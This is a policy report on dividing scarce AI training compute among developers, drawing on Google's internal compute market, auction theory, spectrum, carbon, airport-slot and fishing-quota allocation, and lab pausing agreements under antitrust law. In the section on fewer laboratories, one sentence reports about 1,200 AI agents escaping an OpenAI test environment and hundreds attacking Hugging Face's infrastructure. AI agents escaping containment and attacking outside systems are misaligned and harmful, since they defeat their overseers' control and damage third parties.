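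Google requires a team to have enough credits to sustain its bid for 120 minutes, which keeps prices steadier and makes abuse harder. It also caps each team's bid at a multiple of its income, so that a team can't save credits for months and then spend them all at once.

Some loopholes remain. Teams pay only for chips they occupy, so a team could bid for a job that needs every chip of one type in one location. The job would probably never start and the team would pay nothing, but its bid would raise the price for everyone else. A business unit could also issue many credits, let its teams save them, and then issue far fewer, which would make the saved credits more valuable. Google's policies forbid employees from intentionally disrupting one another's work, but competing companies would have no common employer to impose such a rule.

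### Results and proofs

Sivan and colleagues compare the marketplace with a conventional pool of similar size, for one popular type of chip. On average, jobs occupied 93% of the chips in the marketplace and 75% in the conventional pool. Opportunistic work, which fills spare chips without anyone deciding that it deserves priority, took up 33.5% of the conventional pool and 5.67% of the marketplace.

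The marketplace can also borrow chips that Google keeps in reserve for surges in user traffic, or that have arrived early for another unit, because it can return them within minutes. Over ten weeks, borrowed chips increased its capacity by about 25% or more.

These figures come from the system's designers, and the two pools may have run different kinds of work. High occupancy also doesn't prove that the work was more valuable, although having to spend credits gives teams a reason to avoid pointless jobs. The system interrupts running jobs somewhat more often than static quotas do, and in about 10% of cases a team with enough quota still has to compete for chips in the location it needs. The marketplace therefore suits flexible experiments better than a frontier run that needs the same chips for months.

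Sivan and colleagues also analyse a simplified market with one type of chip and prove that its outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other division would make one team better off without making another worse off. A better division would have to cost more in total at the market prices, since otherwise the teams would have bought those chips instead. But every division contains the same chips at the same prices, so the total can't be higher.

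They also prove that a team paying f times the average price receives at least 1/f of its fair share, which depends on its weight. For example, a team that often needs chips at busy times and pays 25% more than average would still get at least 80% of its fair share.

By contrast, when n teams share compute, Karma and similar mechanisms can leave a team with only 1/n of its fair share. Suppose five equal teams share five chips for five days, and one team needs all five chips on the first day and none afterwards. Its fair share is five chip-days, but Karma gives it one chip on the first day, and it has no use for chips later. In the market, it could spend all its credits on the first day and get all five chips.

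The market's advantage in this example depends partly on foresight. The proofs assume that teams can forecast their needs and future prices, whereas Karma is given no information about later demand. They also assume that chips are always scarce and that no team is large enough to affect prices. Pareto efficiency also does not mean that the company gets the most value from its chips. The outcome could be Pareto efficient even if Google gave a large weight to a unit whose work was useless.

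### When the bidders are rivals

Google's executives can settle disputes about which team's work matters most, but nobody has that authority over competing companies. A government could grant credits to developers, but its formula could again reward them for splitting up, exaggerating their needs or having used a lot of compute in the past. A market could still improve on the formula, because developers could save credits for urgent work.

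Rival developers may also be large enough to influence the price. Suppose A values each of 240 units at $3 million, and all buyers pay the same price. If A asks for all 240, the price has to rise to $2.9 million before the other developers reduce their requests to the remaining 160. A's gain is $100,000 a unit, or $24 million. If A asks for only 200, the price falls to $2 million and A's gain rises to $200 million. The other developers get 40 more units, although they value those units less than A does.

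*Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) shows that this problem is common when all winners pay the same price. In experiments the paper cites, bidders reduced their demand, though less when they had more competitors. If winners pay their own bids instead, they still have a reason to bid less than the units are worth to them, and neither type of auction is always more efficient. Demand reduction can suit an allocator that wants to help small developers, because it leaves them more compute at a lower price. But in the example it also cuts the allocator's revenue from $1.16 billion to $800 million.

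A large developer might also buy compute to keep it from a rival. Suppose 100 units would let C train a competing model and earn $300 million. A's own uses for these units are worth only $100 million, but it would lose $350 million in profit if C released its model. A is therefore willing to pay up to $450 million, and it wins the units for just over $300 million.

The result is best for the two companies combined, but not necessarily for the public. If customers would gain $500 million from lower prices and better products, giving the units to C would produce a net benefit of $450 million ($300 million for C, minus A's loss of $350 million, plus the customers' gain), compared with $100 million from giving them to A. *When do auctions ensure the welfare‐maximizing allocation of scarce inputs?* cites a similar warning by Cramton and colleagues that an established company's bid includes more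 than the value of using the input.

A wouldn't have to buy everything to shut out its rivals. If a useful run takes at least 100 units, A could buy 301 and leave 99, too few for anyone else. Since A claims to need 500, it would be hard for an outsider to tell whether A wanted the 301 units for its own work or to exclude others.

Eső, Nocke and White (2007), in *Competition for Scarce Resources*, model identical firms that buy production capacity and then compete to sell the same product. The firms buy equal amounts if capacity is very scarce, but if it is plentiful enough, one firm buys more than it uses in order to keep the product's price high. Eső, Nocke and White mention that large petrol companies in Britain bought filling stations and filled the underground tanks with concrete.

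A could exclude its rivals while keeping all its chips busy. Eső and colleagues' model might suggest that AI developers wouldn't hoard compute when only 400 units are available to meet claims for 1,000, but it doesn't include a minimum size for a useful run. A better auction format wouldn't solve the problem. The model already assumes a Vickrey auction, in which winners pay what their units would have been worth to the bidders they displaced. This removes the incentive to understate demand, but A's honest bid would still include the profit it would make by keeping C out.

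### Limits, restricted credits and discounts

The most direct protection is a limit on how much one developer may hold. If nobody could buy more than 150 of the 400 units, A and B could take at most 300, and C could still buy the 100 it needs for a useful run. But if a useful run took 200 units, the same limit would prevent everyone from training a frontier model. The limit would also have to cover affiliates, rented compute and later resale, since A could otherwise let another company bid and then buy the units from it.

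A limit may also reduce the seller's revenue, as measures to promote competition tend to do (Rey and Salant, 2024, *Allocating essential inputs*). Selling the units in stages is another option. In the model in *Making Auctions for Transport Capacity to Roll*, an established company that faces no limit can block new competitors if all the capacity is sold at once, but a series of sales may give it a reason to let one in.

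Credits that developers can't buy or sell would stop A from outbidding others with cash. A could still save its credits to exclude rivals. If each of the five developers earned and bid 100 credits a round, A would need more than eleven rounds' income to buy 301 units in one round, and it would have to go without compute while it saved. If credits were proportional to claims, A would need only about three rounds' income.

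Such credits have drawbacks too. A developer with no good use for compute might spend its credits on trivial work, since it couldn't spend them on anything else. If it could resell the compute, A's money would matter again. Feeding America lets food banks resell food, but only for shares, and it takes 10% of the proceeds. Its supply of more than a million pounds of food a day also means that a food bank that loses one auction can soon bid in another, whereas a developer that lost an annual permit auction would have to wait a year.

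Discounts for small bidders do less to prevent exclusion. With a 25% discount, C could bid up to $400 million for the 100 units and pay $300 million. A would still outbid C, but would now have to pay more than $400 million. C would need a discount of more than a third to win, and would still have to raise the $300 million. The allocator would also have to check who owned C, as the FCC had to do with Northstar and SNR.

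## What happened when other scarce permits were given away, drawn by lot or auctioned?

For decades, governments have divided scarce permits such as mobile-telephone licences, carbon allowances, airport slots and fishing quotas among large and small companies. They have used free allocation, lotteries and auctions. In each case, some applicants changed their behaviour to gain more from the allocation rule.

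### US mobile-telephone licences

The FCC, the US communications regulator, has tried three ways of choosing who gets a licence. For cellular telephone service, it divided the country into 734 local markets with two licences in each. It initially reserved one licence in each market for companies outside the wired telephone business.

In the first 30 markets, the FCC held comparative hearings, in which applicants argued before officials that they would serve the public best. The FCC received 141 applications for the reserved licences, or about five for each. Applicants paid lawyers and engineers to find small advantages over their rivals, and the decisions often led to long lawsuits. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, reports critics' complaints that the choice often came down to insignificant differences or political favouritism.

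The FCC then used lotteries for the other 1,408 licences. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) reports that each citizen could enter once per market, and that applicants had to show they had the money and skill to build a network. Firms known as "application mills" produced the necessary engineering and financial documents for thousands of newly formed telephone companies. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, or about 280 for each licence. Hazlett puts the money wasted on them at $500 million to $1 billion, which is $1,250 to $2,500 per application.

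Entering the lottery made sense for anyone who could resell a licence. McCaw Cellular sent an employee around the country to buy licences from the winners, who included a group of dentists and the owner of a beauty salon, according to RCR Wireless. One winner expected $100,000, and McCaw's buyer was prepared to pay $700,000. At odds of 1 in 280, a prize of that size is worth $2,500 per entry on average.

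Resale eventually moved licences to companies that could use them, but slowly. The FCC told Congress that the average time from application to award was 720 days with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. The lottery figure excludes resale time. Critics cited in the US Government Accountability Office's *Telecommunications* (2005) said that several years could pass before a licence reached a company able to build a network. Kwerel and Strack (2001) add in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights* that owners may hold out for a higher price when a buyer needs many licences.

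Auctions began in July 1994, and the first ten licences, for national paging services, raised $617 million in five days. Speculators had little reason to bid because they could no longer get a licence for nothing. But large companies could outbid small ones, so the FCC reserved a large group of mobile licences, the "C block", for small businesses. It gave them a 25% discount and let them pay over ten years, with only interest due for the first six.

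The small businesses bid more than $10 billion. Even after adjusting for the easy terms, their bids came to about $0.80 per person covered for each megahertz of spectrum, compared with about $0.50 in an earlier auction open to large companies. Bazelon and colleagues cite some observers who said bidders could gamble that the licences would gain value before the main payments fell due, and walk away if they didn't. Two winners defaulted immediately. Pocket Communications, which owed more than $1 billion for 43 licences, sought bankruptcy protection in 1997. NextWave, the largest winner, did so in 1998, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that the FCC could not cancel its licences for missed payments.

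The evidence on whether auctions helped small companies is mixed. RCR Wireless reports that 484 of 608 auction winners belonged to the groups Congress wanted to help, mainly small businesses, but this figure doesn't measure the value of what they won. When GAO asked a panel of experts whether auctions made it easier for new companies to enter the industry, eight said easier, eight said harder and three saw no effect.

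A lottery for compute would attract speculators for the same reason. Suppose the allocator gives away four licences, each for a run of 100 units, and a unit is worth $2 million, so each licence is worth $200 million. If anyone could enter for $1 million and resell a winning ticket, new applicants could expect a profit until about 800 had entered. Together they would have spent $800 million on applications, as much as the four licences were worth. Our five developers would win very few licences and would have to buy the rest from speculators. The allocator could admit only companies that already train models, but judging by the application mills, paperwork alone would probably not prove that they do.

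The C block matters for any plan to sell permits to small developers on credit. A developer that pays later can bid high, train its model, and default if the model fails. The allocator could release permits in stages as payments arrive, which would limit its losses to one stage. It should also make sure it can reclaim unused permits if the developer goes bankrupt.

### The European carbon market

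The EU's Emissions Trading System began in 2005. It caps the total emissions of power stations and heavy industry, and companies need one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. At first, governments gave nearly all the allowances away, mostly in proportion to past emissions, so the heaviest emitters received the most.

Power companies then raised electricity prices and made windfall profits, although they had paid nothing for most of their allowances. Suppose an allowance sells for €20 and generating a megawatt-hour uses one. A company that uses the allowance gives up the €20 it could have earned by selling it, so it will want a higher electricity price to make up for this. If the price rises by €20, customers pay the carbon price and the company keeps the money.

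In the US mobile market, Kwerel and Strack found that operators with free licences charged no less than operators that had bought theirs. Kwerel and Strack were FCC staff defending their agency's auctions. But according to the FCC's price comparison, the companies that acquired the reserved licences in New York and Los Angeles in 1990 charged the same as or less than competitors with free licences. If compute permits worked in the same way, 200 free permits worth $2 million each would give A's shareholders $400 million without making A's services any cheaper.

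Companies do not always pass on the price of allowances to customers. European cement makers told interviewers that they hadn't, partly because they feared losing future free allowances (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015, *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*). Allowances were cheap at the time of the interviews.

From 2013, most power companies had to buy their allowances. Factories in industries exposed to foreign competition still received free ones, but under a new formula:

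free allowances = benchmark × past output × correction factor × activity factor

The benchmark is roughly the average emissions per tonne of product at the most efficient 10% of plants. A dirty factory receives the same number of allowances as a clean one that made the same amount, so it has to buy more, whereas grandfathering by emissions gave the dirty factory more allowances. Past output was a plant's median annual output in 2005–08 or 2009–10, whichever was higher. The correction factor reduced everyone's allowances by about 6% in 2013 and by more in later years.

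The activity factor was supposed to stop nearly idle plants from collecting full allowances. A plant that made at least 50% of its past output received its full allowances. Below 50% it received half, below 25% a quarter, and below 10% nothing.

Branger and colleagues show why a plant might produce more than it could sell locally. A plant that used to make 1 million tonnes a year of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, might now have orders for only 400,000. If it made only that much, it would lose half its allowances, but making another 100,000 tonnes would let it keep them all. At €8 a tonne of carbon dioxide, the half it would have lost is worth about €2.9 million, and the extra emissions cost about €0.6 million. The plant would gain €2.3 million, minus whatever it lost on the unwanted clinker.

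Many cement plants raised output in 2012 to keep their allowances for 2013. Branger and colleagues studied 246 plants, 117 of them in countries where demand for cement had collapsed. They estimate that 50 of these 117 should have lost allowances, but only 20 did. Companies moved production between plants, exported clinker and put more of it in their cement. They made 6.4 million tonnes more clinker than they otherwise would have, or 5% of EU output, and emitted an extra 5.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In Greece, clinker output was 56% higher than it would otherwise have been, and in Spain it was 28% higher.

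The totals are uncertain because they depend on a model of what the plants would have made without the thresholds. The 95% range for excess clinker is 2.3 to 10.2 million tonnes. The change in behaviour is easier to see, because an unusual number of plants in the countries with low demand operated just above 25% or 50% of past output in 2012.

The thresholds cut free allowances for cement by only about 4%. Branger and colleagues calculate that tying allowances directly to the previous year's output would have cut them by 32%. Their calculation assumes companies would have produced the same amount under both rules, but a company that earns allowances for every tonne has a reason to produce more. An allocator with exactly 400 units would also have to scale everyone's awards to fit the total.

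Smaller steps are another remedy. The French climate institute I4CE suggested a threshold every 5%, together with more recent production data. For the plant in the example, each step would be worth about €290,000. Making enough extra clinker to move up a full step would cost about €320,000 in emissions alone, so only a plant already close to the next step would gain. Since 2021, the EU has adjusted free allowances when a plant's two-year average output changes by more than 15%.

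The EU also kept 5% of the allowances for 2013–20 in a reserve, mainly for new and expanding plants. A new plant's free allowances depended on its capacity. Branger and colleagues cite research that found that free allowances for newcomers work like a subsidy for building plants and can lead companies to build too many. They also cite a study of US cement that found that old, inefficient plants would stay open longer if closing meant losing their allowances. A compute reserve that based awards on the size of a newcomer's data centre could lead E to build a larger one than it needed.

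### Airport slots

A slot is the right to take off or land at a busy airport at a particular time. Under international guidelines, which the EU has written into law, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time can keep it for the same season the following year. Slots that airlines lose or hand back go into a pool with any newly created ones. Coordinators offer half of the pool to new entrants first.

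Airlines have flown nearly empty planes to keep their slots. In the winter of 2006–07, British Mediterranean Airways flew between London Heathrow and Cardiff without passengers after it stopped serving another route. When the pandemic began in 2020, airlines were running flights with few passengers, so the EU suspended its rule that they must use 80% of their slots to keep them. It later restored the rule with a lower threshold. Lufthansa's chief executive said in December 2021 that his group would have to operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to protect its slots. That number is the company's own claim. Lufthansa wanted looser rules, and the European Commission replied that airlines could already apply for exemptions.

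New entrants' share is half of the pool, not half of all slots. At a full airport, few slots return to the pool, and those that do are often at unpopular times. If our five developers held permanent rights to the 400 units and returned 10, new applicants would have first call on 5, a quarter of what E wants.

An airline stops counting as a new entrant once it has more than a handful of slots at the airport. Critics argue that this limit spreads slots among airlines too small to challenge the incumbent. At Heathrow, British Airways and its sister companies still hold about half the slots.

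Airlines can buy and sell slots at Heathrow, and Oman Air reportedly paid $75 million for one daily pair of takeoff and landing slots in 2016. Unlike the 80% rule, trading gives an incumbent a reason to give up a slot it uses badly. But the newcomer pays a high price for something the incumbent may have received for free. An airline that plans to sell also has a reason to keep flying empty planes until it finds a buyer.

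### Fishing quotas

Many countries limit the total catch of a fish species and divide it into tradable shares. Regulators usually give the first shares away to boat owners based on their catches in certain past years. Iceland introduced such quotas for cod and other species in 1984, based on catches in the previous three years.

Before 1995, regulators controlled the catch in the Alaskan halibut fishery by closing the season early. Boats raced to catch as much as they could, and the season shrank to a few days a year. Once quotas gave each owner a share of the catch, owners could take their time, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

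Each owner's first share of the halibut quota depended on its best five years of catch between 1984 and 1990, so one unusually good year had a limited effect. Under the same rule, if D used 80 units of compute in each of four years and 160 in the fifth, its five-year average would be 96, only 20% above normal. The baseline period also ended more than four years before the quotas took effect, so owners could not increase their share by catching more in the final years before the change. But people who had started fishing after 1990 received nothing and had to buy quota.

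Designing a quota system often takes years, and fishers who expect one have a reason to catch more while their catch may still count towards their quota. US fishery councils try to prevent this by announcing a "control date" early in the debate and warning that later catches may not count. The extra fishing this causes is hard to measure. When a fishery already limits its total catch, the extra effort appears as more boats and shorter seasons, which also have other causes.

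Disputes about records can also inflate a baseline. When New Zealand introduced fishing quotas in 1986, it gave owners a fixed number of tonnes and let them appeal. Successful appeals added so much quota in some fisheries that the permitted catch rose above the level scientists had recommended. Because the tonnages were fixed, the government also had to buy quota back whenever it wanted to reduce the catch. In 1990 it changed the quotas to percentages of the total permitted catch. If compute permits worked the same way, a developer with an 8% share would receive 32 permits under a cap of 400 and 24 if the government lowered the cap to 300, and the government would not have to compensate it for the difference.

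Ownership of fishing quotas became more concentrated once they could be traded. In Iceland, the ten largest companies held roughly a quarter of the quota in the early 1990s and about half two decades later, although the law limits any one company to 12% by value. Alaska set much lower limits and required many owners to be on board when their boats fished, but the number of people holding halibut quota still fell by more than a third in the first fifteen years. Some of this consolidation was useful because there had been too many boats for the fish available.

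The first owners also did much better than those who came later. In 2007, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Iceland had discriminated against two fishermen who had to pay existing holders for fishing quota, while the original holders had received theirs free.

### Baselines, updating, reserves and resale

The worst mistake would be to announce that permanent shares of compute will depend on next year's use. If D doubled its use for that one year, it would gain 27 permits, the same number it gained by doubling its claim under the proportional rule, but it would receive them every year. If the allocator updated shares annually, D would have to waste compute every year to keep them.

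A baseline that ended before anyone discussed the cap avoids this problem but preserves old differences between developers. If D used only 20 units in the baseline year and has since grown to 80, it would receive about 9 permits instead of 32. One compromise is to start with an old baseline and replace free permits with auctions on a fixed schedule. A might receive 200 free permits in the first year, 160 in the second and none from the sixth. Its investors would know in advance how many free permits it would lose, and newcomers would know when they could compete on equal terms.

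Rules that require a minimum level of use cause the most waste when demand falls, as in the Greek cement industry and among airlines in the pandemic. Demand would fall less often if compute were scarce, but a developer between two large training runs can still have too little work to meet the minimum. Suppose D keeps its 32 permits if it uses at least half of them, and receives 16 next time if it uses fewer. If it has useful work for only 12, it could avoid losing 16 permits by running pointless jobs on another 4. If the allocator instead reduced D's permits in small steps, D would gain much less from those jobs. The allocator could also let D lend its permits for a month without counting them as unused.

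A reserve should be a share of the total supply, because a share of returned permits may be close to nothing. Five per cent of 400 is 20 units, enough for E but not for a second newcomer of the same size. If no newcomer applies, the allocator can auction the reserve for that period only, so that it is available to newcomers in the next. It could also reduce a newcomer's benefits gradually as the developer grows, to avoid the problem airlines face when they lose new-entrant status all at once.

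Resale corrects mistakes in the first division, but it also lets developers turn free permits into cash. The allocator could let developers sell permits they bought and require them to return free permits they don't need. But a developer that can't sell a free permit may prefer to waste it rather than return it. The allocator could instead allow the sale and take part of the price, which would leave developers some incentive to sell and return some of the windfall to the public. Either way, Iceland's experience suggests limiting each developer's total holdings before trading starts, since large owners will resist a limit later.

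### How compute differs

Compute loses value much faster than spectrum or fishing rights. A comparative hearing that took 720 days would use up about half of a leading chip's typical time in frontier training, and even an average FCC auction, at 233 days, would take a sixth. An allocator of compute would need to decide within weeks, or divide permits for chips that developers had not yet installed.

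Old baselines are also less informative for AI developers than for cement plants, whose output in 2008 gave some indication of their size in 2013. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute grew about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, so shares based on 2023 would be badly out of date.

The European carbon market covers thousands of plants, so one joining or leaving rarely affects the price. A market in frontier compute might have only five large buyers, and A alone could move the price, as it could in an auction. Benchmarks would also be harder to set. The best 10% of 246 clinker plants is about 25 plants, but the best 10% of five developers is less than one, so the most efficient company would set the standard for everyone. It could make the standard easier to meet by hiding how efficient it was. But a regulator could examine each of five large developers closely, which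 nobody could do with 400,000 lottery entries.

The most important difference from carbon allowances is that the harm from compute depends on how a developer uses it. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever plant emits it, so regulators can let companies trade allowances freely. If C sells 100 compute permits to A, the total stays the same, but A may now be able to train a more dangerous model than either company could have trained before. Saving permits creates the same risk, because a developer could use a year's worth in one enormous run, whereas saving a carbon allowance only delays a tonne of emissions.

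Spectrum is a closer comparison in this respect, because a badly used transmitter can interfere with others. The FCC therefore sets conditions on frequency, location and power, and those conditions still apply after a licence is transferred. An allocator could likewise attach a maximum run size and required safeguards to compute permits, or vary the number of permits a training run needs according to its risk, as Christoph proposes.

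## Could the laboratories agree on shares among themselves?

In the schemes described so far, a government, a supplier or a company's management sets the terms. Developers could instead negotiate their own shares of a voluntary limit. They know their plans better than any regulator does. But each can refuse to sign, so a deal has to leave every developer at least as well off as it expects to be without the deal.

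### What A and C would accept

Suppose our five developers have enough chips for all 1,000 units they want, but consider limiting themselves to 400 because they think unrestricted development is too dangerous. Suppose also that each developer's profit depends on its share of the compute in use.

| | A's units | A's share | C's units | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 500 | 50% | 150 | 15% |
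| Equal percentage cuts | 200 | 50% | 60 | 15% |
| Equal amounts | 100 | 25% | 100 | 25% |

Laboratory A prefers equal percentage cuts, which would preserve its whole lead in capability if returns to compute are logarithmic. Laboratory C prefers equal amounts of compute (the equal-awards rule), which would bring it level with A. A would accept equal amounts only if the slowdown were worth more to it than half its market share. Equal percentage cuts lower no laboratory's share, so all five could accept them, but C may hold out for a larger share.

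C's bargaining power depends on what it could do outside the deal. If the other four went ahead without C and still held the total to 400, C would use its full 150 units, or 37.5% of the total, and A would have only about 147. If they gave up on the deal, C would be back at 15%. Suppose C sees a one-in-four chance that the others would go ahead. Its expected share outside the deal is then about 21%, so it would want about 83 units, instead of 60, to join. The others might well agree, since A would give up only about 13 units. C would settle for less if it too feared an unrestricted race.

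The threat works only if C can get 150 units on its own. If C rents its chips from A, as Anthropic rents from Google, A can decline to renew the contract. C therefore has a reason to sign long contracts with other suppliers before the talks begin. This is another form of overstating need, because a developer that appears to have more compute without a deal can demand more in the talks.

E has almost no such power. If it stayed outside and used all 20 units, the total would be only 12 units higher than if it had accepted a 60% cut, so the others could ignore it, which might suit E. But the large developers could still impose terms on D and E without giving them a vote. If only 400 units were physically available, A, B and C could agree to buy them all, taking about 222, 111 and 67 and leaving none for D and E. Or they could ask the government to turn their percentage cut into law, which would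 leave D with 32 units and E with 8.

Even a deal that everyone prefers can fail if members expect one another to cheat. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. He contrasts this with a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

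### Coordinated pausing

Also in 2023, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* described how such a pause might work. Developers would test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and releasing it. Other developers would then stop work on similar models and hold back related publications. Work would resume once the developer had investigated the problem and the model met a safety threshold.

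Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to pause. In the first, only public pressure makes them pause. In the second, they sign a contract with penalties, although a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. In the third, they all hire the same auditor, which runs the tests and decides when work may resume. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between desirability and feasibility.

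Developers keep their chips during a pause, so the scheme doesn't divide compute. Alaga and Schuett cite advice that developers plan other projects for the computing power a pause frees. How much each developer loses depends on which models count as "similar", which Alaga and Schuett leave open. Suppose A's model fails and the pause covers every model trained with at least 100 units of compute. B, whose model meets that threshold, has to stop, but C, whose model used 60, can continue. If C was six months behind A and the pause lasts four months, C ends up only two months behind. Alaga and Schuett warn that a lagging developer might want to trigger a pause for this reason, particularly if developers use different auditors.

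### Amodei's call for coordination

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed a broader, three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, frontier companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

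The second step could include limits on training compute, on how companies structure their training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. But the three steps don't specify how much compute each company would keep. The evaluators could check whether a company stayed within its share, but the companies would first have to agree on the shares.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for a slower pace. Accepting a particular share is much harder, and even supporters disagree about the method. In July, employees of the leading laboratories had signed the letter asking for tools to pace AI. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory from Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and potentially more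 harmful than helpful. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, preferred that laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

Amodei also wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

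### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output among these.

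A court could see an agreement that A will use 200 units and B 100 as a restriction on output, because compute limits how good a model each can build and how soon. Judges may not accept safety as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and the plaintiffs could claim three times their losses.

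Felstead also points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are evidence of an agreement between the companies. Negotiating shares would add to the evidence, because the developers would have to discuss how much compute each planned to use. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes exchanging technical information about threats, which US authorities have long considered unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, from discussing training investment, release dates or the pace of innovation.

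The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and members that notify the authorities can limit their liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. It would do little for an agreement on compute shares, because the act generally does not protect restrictions on members' other research.

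Pooling resources would be easier to defend. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists it with joint safety testing and information sharing as forms of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risks. If each of our developers gave 5% of its compute to a joint safety project and decided independently how to use the rest, none would have agreed to limit its own models, but the project would barely slow any of them down.

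On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They accept that AI poses safety risks. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan reports. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The companies could answer that endorsing an essay is not the same as agreeing to its terms, especially when the essay set no numerical target for any company.

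### What the government could change

The government could protect the laboratories in several ways, some stronger than others. The Department of Justice is reportedly considering new guidance on safety cooperation, and Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. But guidance covers only how federal agencies intend to enforce the law. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, although a court might find the guidance persuasive.

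Informal government approval would give the laboratories even less protection. Oil companies that jointly bought surplus petrol to support prices in the 1930s argued that federal officials had known about the scheme, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that this gave them no immunity. The same problem could arise if officials hosted talks about compute shares without legal authority to approve the result. The president of the European Commission said she would invite the laboratories to discuss how the EU could support pacing, according to Mondaq, but foreign governments couldn't protect them from US law either.

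An act of Congress would do the most to reduce the antitrust risk. Felstead explains that if the law required every frontier developer to stop at certain capability thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. The same reasoning should apply to a law that set compute shares. Congress or a regulator would then decide the shares, though the laboratories could still influence them, because competitors may generally lobby for a law together.

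The laboratories have not yet obtained this protection. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published on 8 November, described the subscribers' lawsuit but reported no ruling. No waiver or exemption bill appears to have been made public by December.

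### The charge of moat-digging

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. He suspects that the laboratories want protection from competition. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September 2026, meaning that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate. The Indian Express reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

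Lehane answered that the companies needed no waiver to discuss safety. Amodei had replied to an earlier version of the charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models.

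Such exemptions would help some developers in our example and hurt others. Suppose the agreement exempts anyone who needs no more than 100 units. D and E keep their full 80 and 20. If A, B and C divide the other 300 in proportion to their claims, they receive about 167, 83 and 50. C needs almost twice as much as D but receives less. A keeps its two-to-one lead over B, and neither B nor C can overtake A by buying more chips.

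Amodei's reply therefore works for D and E but not for C, because a company close enough to the frontier to threaten the leader is also large enough for the limit to cover. Whether the agreement protected A would depend mostly on how long the shares lasted. If they were permanent, even a much better laboratory could not get more compute. If the members renegotiated every year, C could win a larger share, though A would have a reason to resist.

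### Fewer laboratories to supervise

An agreement among three laboratories would be easier to police than one among ten. If each member independently had a 5% chance of secretly breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 14% with three members and 40% with ten. Fewer laboratories would also need fewer teams of embedded evaluators, since evaluators have to understand each company's systems in detail.

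But if three companies divide the compute that ten would have used, each has more, and a mistake by one can do more damage. Large developers are not always careful. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight. A government that depended on two or three companies for its most capable AI might also hesitate to punish one of them.

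A supervisor can keep its workload manageable without fixing who the members are. It could set a compute threshold that only a few developers exceed, as Belfield proposes, and supervise any newcomer that crosses it. The number of companies is also a poor guide to how hard they compete. In August, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and declined to say whether four or five major laboratories were enough. He saw more danger in existing monopolies over chips, energy and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Fixed compute shares could weaken competition among developers even if every laboratory survived.

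### The lead over China

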